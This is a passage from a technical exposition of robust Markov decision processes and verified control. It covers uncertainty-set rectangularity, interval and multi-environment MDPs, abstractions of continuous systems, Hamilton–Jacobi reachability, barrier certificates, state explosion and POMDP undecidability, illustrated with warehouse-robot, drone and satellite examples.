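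Policy iteration also has a robust version. Suilen and colleagues report that it seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems, but they know of no large experiment that confirms this. Linear programming adapts less well, since its natural robust version is neither linear nor convex. PRISM and Storm can both analyse interval MDPs. The 2024 survey still listed support for L1 sets as a feature that tools should add.

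### Independent choices

The robust update has nature choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, which is valid only if the uncertainty set allows every combination of these choices. Researchers call this property rectangularity because in a rectangle, any allowed width can go with any allowed height. Iyengar (2005) was among the first to use it for robust dynamic programming. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can choose independently for every state-action pair, and s-rectangular if it can choose independently for every state but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. Interval MDPs and the L1 sets above are (s, a)-rectangular.

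Independence makes the problem tractable because it turns nature's task into an ordinary MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), makes this argument precise. Once the robot's controller is fixed, only nature has decisions left. In each state, nature picks a distribution from the allowed set to minimize the robot's value, just as a controller picks an action. If its choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, value iteration finds the best choices for all states together. If the choices are linked, the worst distribution for one state may rule out the worst distribution for another, and a program that considers one state at a time cannot find the combination that minimizes the robot's value.

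In practice, though, uncertain probabilities are often linked. In a different warehouse, for example, the robot has to pass through two aisles, one after the other. A forklift works in one of the aisles all day, but the robot's owner does not know which. The robot collides with probability 0.05 in the aisle with the forklift and with probability 0.01 in the empty one. Whichever aisle the forklift is in, the robot gets through both without a collision with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, which meets a requirement of 0.93.

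A rectangular uncertainty set can only record that each aisle has a collision probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The worst case therefore uses 0.05 for both aisles, as if the forklift were in both, and the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The program then wrongly reports that no controller meets the requirement. The rectangular set contains all the real possibilities and some impossible ones, so a guarantee that holds for the set also holds for the real possibilities. But when the program reports that no controller works, the reason may be a combination that cannot occur. With twenty aisles and one forklift, the estimate would be much further below the true worst case.

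According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), researchers have looked for weaker assumptions because the resulting controllers are overly conservative. One such assumption is s-rectangularity. Another is r-rectangularity, which builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors and lets nature vary each factor independently. Neither is a special case of the other.

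Under s-rectangularity, it matters whether nature sees the robot's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions that each lead to a reward of 50 or 100. Nature picks a number x between 0.1 and 0.9, which is both the probability of getting 50 under action a and the probability of getting 100 under action b. If nature sees the action, it picks 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, so the robot averages 55 with either action. If nature doesn't see the action, the robot can toss a coin between a and b, which earns 75 on average whatever x is. The standard theory of s-rectangular sets assumes that nature does not see the action, which is why the best controllers for such sets may need to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and simple whole-number inputs, the best controller has to choose an action with the irrational probability √3 − 1.

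There is probably little room for an exception that keeps both the links and the easy algorithm. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty of non-rectangular sets to the lack of a contractive Bellman update, one that brings the values closer to the right answer by a fixed factor each time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that some non-rectangular sets work with dynamic programming, but that each of them can be replaced with a rectangular set that gives the same answers.

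### Fixed or changing probabilities

A robot that keeps returning to the start may enter the long corridor several times. Under static uncertainty, the corridor's probabilities are unknown but the same on every trip, which fits a floor with constant grip. Under dynamic uncertainty, they can differ from trip to trip, which fits traffic that changes during the day.

The two versions give the same answer for the interval warehouse. Nature's worst choice on the first trip is also its worst choice on every later trip, so letting it change its choice between trips doesn't make the result any worse. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with the general result that the two versions give equal values for (s, a)-rectangular sets if neither the controller's choices nor nature's depend on the past.

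The distinction matters when the robot could learn from its earlier trips. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot repeatedly leaves a room through one of two doors. One door is open and the other locked, but the robot does not know which. A controller without memory can do no better than toss a coin, which is right half the time. If the same door stays locked, a controller with memory can try one door, record the result, and choose correctly on every later attempt. Memory does not help if nature can swap the doors between attempts.

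An interval MDP would describe each door separately, without the link between them, and so allow both to be locked. No controller can succeed in that case, with or without memory, so learning has no advantage in the rectangular model.

### Which cases are hard to compute

Wiesemann and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Their results, as tabulated by Suilen and colleagues, assume static uncertainty and a discounted reward, where later rewards count for less. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, so an interval is convex but a list of two separate models is not.

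| Uncertainty set | Nature chooses independently for | A best controller may need | Evaluating a given controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | each state and action | neither memory nor randomness | polynomial time |
| Convex | each state | randomness | polynomial time |
| Convex | neither | memory and randomness | NP-hard |
| Not convex | each state and action | neither memory nor randomness | NP-hard |
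| Not convex | each state | memory and randomness | NP-hard |
| Not convex | neither | memory and randomness | NP-hard |

NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The last column is a little surprising, because evaluating a fixed controller is easy when the model's probabilities are known exactly.

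Grand-Clément proves the result in the third row with an argument adapted from Goh and coauthors. A traveller who makes no decisions moves around a map of cities joined by one-way roads. Nature sets the probability of taking each road out of a city, with the extra rule that the probabilities on the roads into each city must also add up to 1. The traveller earns a point on every visit to the home city, and later points count for less, so nature lowers the score by keeping the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The extra rule guarantees a return, and it means the average time between visits is at most the number of cities on the map. Nature can achieve the lowest possible score exactly when the map has a round trip that visits every city once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case score is also NP-hard.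 The difficulty comes entirely from the extra rule, which links nature's choices in different cities.

The cases in the lower half of the table are often easier in practice than they look. Suppose an expert lists three candidate distributions for each action in each state. This set is not convex, but the inner problem is trivial because the program only computes three sums and takes the smallest. Grand-Clément explains that, if nature chooses independently in each state, evaluating a controller without memory never requires the set to be convex. The robust update minimises a weighted sum, and adding mixtures of the candidates to the set does not change the minimum. The NP-hardness in the fourth and fifth rows therefore concerns sets whose shape makes even a single inner problem difficult.

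Convexity does affect which controller is best. In the room with two doors, the uncertainty set contains only two models, and memory helps. If nature may also choose any mixture of the two, it can make each door open at random on half of the attempts. The robot then learns nothing from one attempt about the next, and again it can do no better than toss a coin.

### Families of models and policy trees

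For the forklift that works in one of two aisles, the owner can write down two complete models, one for each position, instead of using intervals. Suilen and colleagues call a finite collection of MDPs with the same states and actions a multi-environment MDP. It preserves every dependency between the probabilities because the same complete model applies from start to finish. The program evaluates both warehouse models and gets 0.9405 for each.

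When the robot has more choices and there are more models, the problem falls into the last row of the table. A single controller for all the models may have to remember what it has seen to work out which model it is in. This is a special case of a partially observable MDP, in which the controller cannot see the full state. Here, it cannot see which model it is in. The special case is somewhat easier. Deciding whether some controller reaches a goal with certainty is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs, so a program can do it with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not quickly. For partially observable MDPs in general, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete and provably takes exponential time.

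Often somebody can tell the robot which model it is in, so it does not have to work this out. For example, the staff who install the robot will know where an obstacle stands, even if the designer did not. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024), in *Policies Grow on Trees*, therefore look for a small collection of controllers that covers every model for which a controller exists. They arrange the collection as a decision tree, in which each branching point tests one parameter, such as the obstacle's column, and each leaf either holds a controller or records that none exists.

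Češka's slides, *Controller Synthesis under Model Uncertainty and Structural Constraints*, show how the algorithm builds this tree. It first looks for one controller that works for the whole family by solving a game in which nature can pick a different model at every step, after seeing the robot's action. This gives nature too much power, since it can move the obstacle between steps. A controller that meets the requirement against this opponent is therefore guaranteed to work for each real model, and the algorithm stores it in a leaf.

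If that fails, the algorithm checks whether the robot could meet the requirement with nature cooperating. If it could not, no model in the family has a suitable controller, and the leaf stays empty. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the algorithm looks for a parameter to which nature gave different values at different steps, splits the family along that parameter, and repeats the procedure on each part.

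The two aisles show why splitting helps. With a requirement of 0.93, the game against a hostile nature gives 0.9025, because nature moves the forklift along with the robot. A cooperative nature keeps the forklift out of the way and gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The requirement lies between these values, so the algorithm splits the family by the forklift's position. Each part contains one model, whose value of 0.9405 meets the requirement. The algorithm starts from the same pessimistic assumption of independence as an interval MDP, but drops that assumption where it prevents a decision.

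On one benchmark with 94 million MDPs, Andriushchenko and colleagues took less than 30 minutes to find 246 controllers that together covered every model with a solution. Solving the models one at a time covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The method works when many models can share a controller, which is not the case in every family. On the rocks-6-4 benchmark, which has about 7,000 models, the tree needed roughly one controller for every three models, and Češka reports that building it took about five times as long as solving the models separately.

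A tree also gives a weaker guarantee than a robust controller. It shows that each model has a suitable controller, but someone has to find out which model applies before the robot sets off. If the forklift's position is still unknown then, and different positions need different controllers, the tree does not help, and the harder problem of finding one controller for all positions remains.

### How much error a controller can tolerate

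Robust value iteration takes the uncertainty set as given. One can also ask how large the errors can become before the guarantee fails. Kučera and Stražovský gave an early answer in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2005. They call a controller ε-robust if it still meets its specification after every probability in the model has changed by at most ε, and they proved that a program can decide whether such a controller exists. The result covers controllers that may randomise but have no memory, and specifications in PCTL extended with statements about long-run averages, such as the average time needed to serve a request.

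The proof translates the question into a single statement about real numbers: there are action probabilities for which the specification holds under every allowed change to the model and every behaviour of the environment. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. The statement grows only polynomially with the model, but deciding it takes exponential time, so the result shows what is possible in principle. For controllers with memory, it is undecidable whether a controller satisfying a PCTL specification exists, even when the model's probabilities are exact.

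To find the largest tolerable ε, Kučera and Stražovský start at 1/2 and repeatedly halve the step, moving up if a robust controller exists and down if not. The warehouse is small enough to solve by hand. The short corridor succeeds with probability 0.95 − ε in the worst case, so it tolerates errors of up to 0.02. In the long corridor, the worst case shifts probability ε from the dock to the collision and leaves the probability of a return at 0.28. The probability of success is then (0.70 − ε)/0.72, which stays at or above 0.93 until ε reaches about 0.030.

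By this measure the long corridor is the more robust choice, although it failed the interval check above. Both calculations are correct, but the uniform ε allows the same error in every number in the table, whereas the owner's intervals allow much larger errors in the long corridor than in the short one. A controller is therefore robust only relative to a particular uncertainty set, and changing the set can change which controller is more robust.

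### Transitions that no model in the set contains

Kučera and Stražovský do not allow a change that turns a zero probability into a positive one, because this would make an impossible event possible. Suilen and colleagues build the same restriction, which they call graph preservation, into their definition of an interval MDP. Each transition either is absent from every model in the set or has a lower bound above zero. Algorithms rely on this restriction because the graph search before value iteration then gives the same result for every model in the set. Some methods for interval MDPs do not need the positive lower bound, but a transition still has to appear in the model before anyone can give it a range.

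In the interval table, the short corridor has two outcomes, the dock and a collision, and every model in the set divides the whole probability between them. Suppose that on 5% of trips the robot gets stuck behind a pallet in the short corridor, and that it docks on 95% of the others. Its real chance of docking is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The robust guarantee of 0.94 does not cover this, because it is the worst case only among the models in the set, and none of them includes the robot getting stuck.

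A wider interval would have covered this mistake. If the owner had allowed a collision probability of up to 0.10, the computed guarantee would have been 0.90, because a stuck robot fails a docking specification just as a crashed one does. But the owner would have needed to suspect already that the numbers left something out, and a wider interval works only if the missing event resembles one in the table. A stuck robot also blocks the short corridor for the next delivery, and no choice of ranges for these three states can represent that.

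## Turning a continuous system into a finite model

Value iteration stores a number for every state, so it needs a finite list of states. The warehouse table had only three because it left out everything that happens while the robot is driving. A controller that steers the robot needs its position and speed, and a heating controller needs temperatures. These are real numbers, so these systems have infinitely many states.

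Engineers usually describe such systems with equations. Suppose the robot drives along a straight corridor, and once per second its controller chooses a movement of up to 1.4 metres forwards or backwards. Wheel slip adds a random error. If x is the current position, u the chosen movement and w the error, the next position is

x′ = x + u + w

Describing the state of most systems takes several numbers, and a system's dimension is how many it takes. A simple drone model has dimension six, with three coordinates for position and three for velocity. The equation then becomes x′ = Ax + Bu + q + w, where x is the list of numbers describing the state, the matrices A and B describe how the current state and the control input u affect the next state, and q is a known influence such as heat leaking through a wall.

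A program can compute a verified controller for such a system by first building an abstraction, a finite model whose guarantees also hold for the equations. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for linear equations even when the noise distribution is unknown.

### From cells to a controller

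The modeller first divides a bounded part of the state space into cells, usually boxes. Each cell becomes one state of an MDP, and one extra state represents everything outside the bounded part and counts as failure. The boundaries of the goal and the obstacles must follow cell edges, so that no cell lies partly inside and partly outside any of them.

Each action aims at a target point, usually the centre of a cell. An action is available in a cell only if, from every point of that cell, some allowed control input would bring the system exactly to the target in the absence of noise. Suppose cells are one metre long and a robot is somewhere between 3 and 4 metres. To reach the target at 4.5 metres, a robot at 3.9 has to move 0.6 metres, but a robot at 3.0 has to move 1.5, which is more than the allowed control inputs can achieve. The action is therefore unavailable, and in this model the robot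 can never deliberately leave its cell. With half-metre cells, a robot between 3 and 3.5 metres can aim at 4.25, because it needs to move at most 1.25 metres.

The control input depends on the robot's exact position and cancels out any difference between starting points within a cell, so the robot always ends up at the target plus the random error. One row of probabilities can therefore represent the infinitely many starting points in the cell.

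To estimate these probabilities, the program adds each recorded error to the target point and counts how many results land in each cell. Suppose 90 out of 100 land in the target's own cell. The formula Badings and colleagues derive then gives an interval from about 0.74 to 0.98, with 99% confidence. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 0.85 to 0.94. A large model needs much more than 99% confidence in each interval, because a single wrong interval can invalidate the result. One of their models has up to 6.4 million different intervals. To be 95% confident that all of them are correct, they allow each one less than an eight-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

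The result is an interval MDP, which PRISM solves with robust value iteration. If the guaranteed probability of success is too low but the best case within the intervals is high enough, the program collects more samples and tries again. If the best case is also too low, more samples will not help, though smaller cells might.

While driving, the robot measures its position, looks up its cell and that cell's target, and solves the equation for u. At 3.2 metres with a target of 4.25, it moves 1.05 metres. This procedure is a feedback controller for the original system, and within each cell it is a linear formula.

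The method requires that the controller can push the system in every direction of the state space. A vehicle with one motor usually cannot reach both a chosen position and a chosen speed in a single step. Badings and colleagues therefore treat two steps as one, so the controller can choose two inputs, such as accelerating and then braking.

### Why the guarantee carries over

The proof relies on a simulation relation, which links each point of the continuous system to the cell that contains it. The relation requires the system's starting point to lie in the MDP's starting cell. It also requires that, for every point in a cell and every action available there, some control input gives the continuous system the same probability of landing in each cell as that action gives in the MDP.

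If both conditions hold, the continuous system can follow any controller for the MDP step by step. The probability of being in each cell is the same in both after one step, and therefore after every later step. The goal and the obstacles consist of whole cells, so the probability of reaching the goal safely is also the same. If the MDP has probability intervals instead of exact probabilities, robust value iteration gives a lower bound on this probability, provided that every interval contains the true value.

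The relation holds in only one direction, because the continuous robot can do things that the MDP cannot. With one-metre cells, for example, the real robot can drive down the corridor, but the model has no action for it. The system may therefore have a controller even if the program finds none for the abstraction.

Many other abstraction methods pick a few fixed control inputs and compute where each would take a whole cell. Different points in the cell lead to slightly different probabilities, and in many of these methods the resulting error grows with the number of time steps. Badings and colleagues avoid this error, so their guarantee can also cover runs without a time limit.

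The guarantee still covers only the equations, which must be linear with exactly the right A and B. It also assumes the noise during operation comes from the same distribution as the recorded samples, which Badings and colleagues admit may be questionable in practice. A drone's designers could easily violate this by recording wind only in summer. Nonlinear equations make it harder to work out which actions are available. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, planned to approximate them with linear pieces and treat the approximation error as a bounded disturbance. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, later built interval MDPs for unknown nonlinear systems from recorded transitions. Their method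 still needs a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly.

### A satellite, a drone and a heated room

The experiments in the 2023 paper on non-Gaussian noise ran on a computer with 32 cores and 64 GB of memory.

| System | Dimension | Abstract states | Transitions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite docking | 6 | 158,125 | 339 million | about 70 minutes |
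| Drone in turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 9–24 million | 2–9 minutes for each sample size |
| One heated room | 2 | 383 | 64,029 | 3–9 seconds |

In the satellite problem, a spacecraft has to reach another within 16 time steps and avoid a third one between them. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and in simulation the controller succeeded with probability 0.74. Both numbers are low because Badings and colleagues deliberately chose strong noise. The guarantee is lower than the simulated result because it relies on worst-case assumptions. If the mission required a probability of 0.7, this method would not have proved the controller good enough, although it apparently was.

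These two figures come from 3,200 noise samples. With 20,000, the model grew to 560 million transitions and no longer fitted into memory. The researchers instead worked backwards one time step at a time and merged cells with similar values, keeping the lowest value in each group. Keeping the lowest value can only make the guarantee more cautious. The method needs a separate small model for every time step, so it works only for tasks with a deadline.

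The number of transitions rose because the larger sample reached cells that the smaller one had missed. If no sample lands in a cell, the program gives the transition to it a probability of zero, so a rare gust that is missing from the data is also missing from every model in the uncertainty set, like the pallet in the short corridor. But by the researchers' formula, such a transition could have a probability of almost 0.9% even with 3,200 samples. The stated confidence level does not seem to cover this omission.

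The drone had to have a probability of at least 0.75 of reaching a target area within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The method could guarantee this with 3,200 samples or more. In light turbulence the controller flew the drone through a short, narrow gap, and in strong turbulence it took a longer, safer route.

Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP for the drone in strong turbulence, using the observed frequencies as if they were exact. They simulated 10,000 flights for each sample size. The controllers from the ordinary MDP did much worse than predicted, whereas those from the interval MDP always did at least as well as predicted. This is good evidence for using intervals, but it doesn't test the equations, because the simulation used the same equations as the model.

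For the heated room, the researchers compared their method with StocHy, an earlier tool that requires the exact noise distribution. StocHy gave similar guarantees but took 45 minutes. For a four-dimensional model of a two-room building, the abstraction had 35,721 states and up to about 200 million transitions.

### Unknown parameters as well as noise

A drone's controller may face changing wind and a fixed but unmeasured mass. Engineers can sample the wind and estimate probabilities, but they may know only that the mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, with no reason to think one value likelier than another. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) handle these two kinds of uncertainty differently within one interval MDP.

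The program first assumes a nominal mass of 1 kg and works out which actions are available. If the drone actually has mass m, the same control input takes it somewhere slightly different. The difference is

[A(m) − A(1)]x + [B(m) − B(1)]u

The program computes a region that contains this difference for every allowed mass, every point in the cell and every control input. It adds the region to each noise sample, so each sample gives a box of possible next states instead of a single point. If the whole box lies inside a cell, the drone lands in that cell whatever its mass. If the box only partly overlaps the cell, the drone may land there. The number of boxes wholly inside the cell determines the lower end of the probability interval, and the number that overlap it at all determines the upper end, each with a margin for sampling error.

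Suppose 70 out of 100 boxes lie inside a cell and 85 touch it. More wind samples would shrink the margins. But if these proportions stayed the same, the interval would never get narrower than 0.70 to 0.85, because wind data can't reduce the uncertainty about the drone's weight.

Badings and colleagues tested this on a drone flying in a straight line, with 480 cells and almost no random noise. The computation took about three seconds. In simulation, the robust controllers performed at least at the guaranteed level for every mass in the allowed range. Controllers computed for a mass of exactly 1 kg fell below their guaranteed level from 6% of starting states when the drone's mass was at the edge of the range.

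The same trick can split a large system into smaller ones. A building with five rooms has dimension ten, because each room has an air temperature and a radiator temperature. Even a model of two rooms on the coarsest grid needed more memory than the computer had. The researchers therefore treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. The specification requires every room to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so two neighbours can differ by at most 5 °C. Each room then becomes a separate problem of dimension two, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. However, each room's controller has to work even if the neighbouring rooms are always at the worst possible temperature.

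### Coarse cells and fine cells

Badings and colleagues solved the single-room problem, with a radiator of uncertain power, on several grids.

| Grid | Abstract states | Transitions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 25 | 378 | 0.10 million | 6 seconds |
| 35 × 45 | 1,578 | 2.9 million | 30 seconds |
| 70 × 100 | 7,003 | 82 million | 475 seconds |

Finer grids gave higher guaranteed probabilities for the same reason as in the corridor. A small cell fits more easily into the set of points from which a target is reachable, so more actions are available. But the finest grid has about 19 times as many states as the coarsest and about 800 times as many transitions. Transitions grow faster than states because each cell has more actions and the noise spreads each action's results over more cells.

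Adding dimensions increases the number of cells much faster than refining the grid does. With 100 cells per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million cells. A six-dimensional system needs 10¹², and storing a single 8-byte number for each takes 8 terabytes. A more realistic drone model also tracks the drone's orientation and how fast it is turning, which brings the dimension to twelve. That requires 10²⁴ cells and 8 trillion terabytes. The satellite model needed far fewer cells because it divided two of its dimensions into 23 and 11 cells and the other four into only five each. Its cells were therefore large, which may be part of the reason its guarantee was weak.

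Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, store the transitions more compactly by assuming that the noise affects each coordinate independently. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product of one probability per coordinate. With four dimensions and ten cells along each, the program stores 40 intervals for each state and action instead of up to 10,000. The method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP, and its guaranteed probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher. The largest system tested was a four-dimensional planar robot. The model still needs a state for every cell, so the number of states grows as fast as before.

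*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) tightens the guarantees in another way, by bounding the probability of landing in a group of cells as well as in each single cell. Suppose a robot aims at the border between two cells, so that it lands in each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With only the single-cell intervals, the worst case is that the robot lands elsewhere with probability 0.4, if the other cells' intervals permit it. Adding the constraint that the robot lands in one of the two cells with probability at least 0.95 reduces this to at most 0.05.

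### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does not build an MDP. It treats control as a game against a disturbance and computes the states from which the controller can always stay safe. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, start from a function ℓ(x) that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest wall. It is zero or negative if the system has already failed. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur before the deadline if the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance makes the worst. In discrete time, the program computes it backwards from the final step K:

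V(x, K) = ℓ(x)

V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) )

Here f gives the next state for control input u and disturbance d. The inner part resembles the robust Bellman update but tracks a safety margin instead of a probability. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure until the deadline; otherwise, a bad enough disturbance makes failure unavoidable.

For example, a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so if it is 3 metres away, its value is 1. If a slippery floor can reduce the braking to 0.8, the robot may need 2.5 metres, and the value falls to 0.5. At 2.2 metres from the wall, the value is negative and the robot's state is already unsafe, although it has not hit anything.

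The method needs the equations of motion, which may be nonlinear, and limits on the controls and disturbances. It needs no probabilities and, like reactive synthesis, treats an unlikely event the same as a certain one. Unbounded noise would make every state unsafe.

Classical solvers compute V on a grid and have strong numerical guarantees, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for an abstraction. Newer methods replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V at a given state. Feng and colleagues start at the final step, where V is known, and train their network backwards in time over successive short windows. For each sampled state, they compare the two extreme settings of each control and each disturbance, and use whichever is better for the player choosing it as a training example. They need only the extremes because they assume that controls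 and disturbances enter the equations linearly.

Feng and colleagues' largest benchmark has 80 dimensions, so even two cells per dimension would make more than 10²⁴ cells. They also trained a controller for a small racing car that takes more than 16,000 sensor values as input, and it avoided collisions on a physical car. These results come from tests, and the training method doesn't guarantee safety. It penalises the network more heavily for rating a state as safe when that state leads to failure in simulation, which should make such mistakes rarer but doesn't prove that none are left.

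*ConDR* (2026) notes that neural versions of the method recover the exact value function only if the network satisfies the equation everywhere without error, which no real training run achieves. It proposes training the network towards a function that is deliberately too pessimistic, so that the predicted unsafe region contains the true one. This is the safer way to err, but without a separate check, a network that misses its training target somewhere could still label an unsafe state as safe.

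### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety with a single function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. B must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. From any state where B is zero or negative, the controller must also have an input that keeps B zero or negative at the next step, whatever the disturbance does. If the controller always chooses such an input, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

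For the robot driving towards the wall, with speed v and distance s, a suitable function is

B = v²/1.6 − s

The first term is the stopping distance when the floor is slippery. B is zero or negative as long as the robot can still stop in time. If it brakes at 0.8 or more, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the wall, so B doesn't increase. One line of algebra proves this for every position and speed, without dividing them into cells.

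Another version handles random noise. It requires B to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and the controller must keep the expected value of B from rising. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. If B starts at 0.05, the system stays safe with probability at least 0.95.

As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, somebody has to supply the equations and either limits on the disturbance or a description of the noise. *ConDR* points out that somebody also has to provide or learn the barrier function beforehand. Basic physics suggests one for a braking robot, but there may be no obvious candidate for a drone with a twelve-dimensional state. Failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

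A neural network can represent B and be trained to satisfy the conditions at many sampled states. Badings and colleagues mention work from 2022 in which Žikelić and coauthors trained a neural controller and its certificate together, for nonlinear systems with random noise but exactly known parameters. Nobody has to trust the training, because a certificate is valid however it was found, provided that the conditions hold at every state. Proving this for the states that were not sampled is difficult. A common method divides the state space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. The boxes can be large where B is far from its limits, but in the worst case their number again grows exponentially with the dimension.

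## Why the computation grows faster than the system

The number of states produced by dividing a continuous system into cells grows exponentially with the system's dimension. Models that are finite from the start have a similar problem, known as state explosion. For example, adding a second identical robot to a warehouse model squares the number of states. Even with one robot, the computation can become unmanageable if the sensors don't measure the full state or the specification is long.

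### More components

Suppose five robots share a floor with 100 positions. The combined model has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ states. Each robot has four possible moves and the controller picks one for every robot at once, so each state has 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions. If every move has two possible results, success and wheel slip, a joint action has 2⁵ = 32 results. The model then has about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ transitions, which would take about 5 petabytes to store at 16 bytes each. A model of one robot has only 800 transitions, but each additional robot multiplies the total by 800. Forbidding robots to share a position removes only about 10% of the states.

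Linear programming solves an MDP in time polynomial in the MDP's size, although the algorithms that tools normally use can take exponential time in the worst case (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026, *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*). But the MDP's size grows exponentially with the number of robots. The modeller may not notice this growth while writing the model, because five robots take only about five times as many lines of PRISM code as one.

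The orchard game is a smaller example. Volk and colleagues' model has 90 states when there are two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and the raven is two steps away. Their model of the full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. They had already left out the number of players and the contents of the basket, because neither affects who wins. Omitting such details is the easiest way to limit state explosion, but somebody has to know which ones are safe to omit.

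### Sensors that hide part of the state

The controllers for the original warehouse could always observe the current state, but real robots often cannot. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations to an MDP, and the controller receives only these. For example, suppose a forklift works in either the left or the right aisle all day, and the robot's sensor reports the correct aisle 80% of the time.

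The robot can summarise everything it has seen in a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, o) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N

The sum runs over all previous states s, O(s′, o) is the probability of observing o in state s′, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If both aisles are equally likely at first, one "left" reading raises the probability of the left aisle from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. A "right" reading cancels out a "left" one, so the belief depends on how many more "left" than "right" readings there have been. That number has no limit, so the robot can have infinitely many beliefs about a forklift that has only two possible positions.

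The robot always knows its own belief, so a program can treat each belief as a state of a new, fully observable MDP. Value iteration on this belief MDP would need a table with infinitely many rows. A deadline makes the number of reachable beliefs finite, but with four actions and two possible readings, that number can still grow eightfold at every step and pass a billion after ten steps.

Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every POMDP, however long it runs. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is true even of the simple question of whether some controller reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The basic intuition is that a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions, so a program may have to search infinitely many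 plans (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011). A program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one that beats the threshold if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

No stopping rule can fix this in general, because a belief can store an unlimited amount of information. Suppose a robot with no sensors is in one of two rooms, and b is the probability that it is in the second. Action 0 changes b to b/2, and action 1 changes it to b/2 + 1/2. If b starts at 0 and the robot takes actions 1, 0 and 1, then b is 0.101 in binary. The digits list every action so far, with the latest first. Roughly speaking, such numbers make it possible to build, for any given computer program, a POMDP in which a plan beats the threshold only if it encodes a complete run of the program that ends in a halt. An algorithm for the threshold question could therefore decide whether any given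 program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The threshold question remains undecidable even when the controller is limited to finite memory, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). Some questions become decidable when the memory is small, but they are still hard. For example, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) addresses whether small-memory controllers can achieve a probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

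Tools therefore compute bounds or look for a good controller that may not be the best. PRISM covers the space of beliefs with a finite grid and computes an upper and a lower bound on the value. In QComp 2023, a comparison of verification tools reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues, each tool had 32 GB of memory and one hour. On a navigation problem of length 4, PRISM ran out of time or memory at every grid resolution above 11. PAYNT, which searches for controllers with a fixed number of memory states, timed out on a similar problem when that number was above five. These runs used default settings on one problem per tool, so better results are probably possible. In PAYNT's runs, a little memory improved the controller a lot and more made much less difference, so the controllers it could not compute may not have been much better.

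### Longer specifications

Suppose a scanner reads an n-bit code on every package that passes the robot. At some point the owner enters a single query code, and the robot must signal whether a package with that code has already passed. An LTL formula for "it has passed" is

F ( package ∧ ⋀ᵢ [ (bᵢ → F (query ∧ bᵢ)) ∧ (¬bᵢ → F (query ∧ ¬bᵢ)) ] )

Here bᵢ means that bit i of the current code is 1. The formula requires a package whose bits all match those of the later query, and the formula's length grows only in proportion to n.

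A nondeterministic automaton can check this formula with roughly 2ⁿ states by guessing which package will match and storing that package's code. A controller cannot guess, because the owner's request is not yet known, so it has to store every code that has passed. There are 2ⁿ codes, and each has either passed or not, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible records. That is about 4.3 billion records for 5-bit codes and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 6-bit codes.

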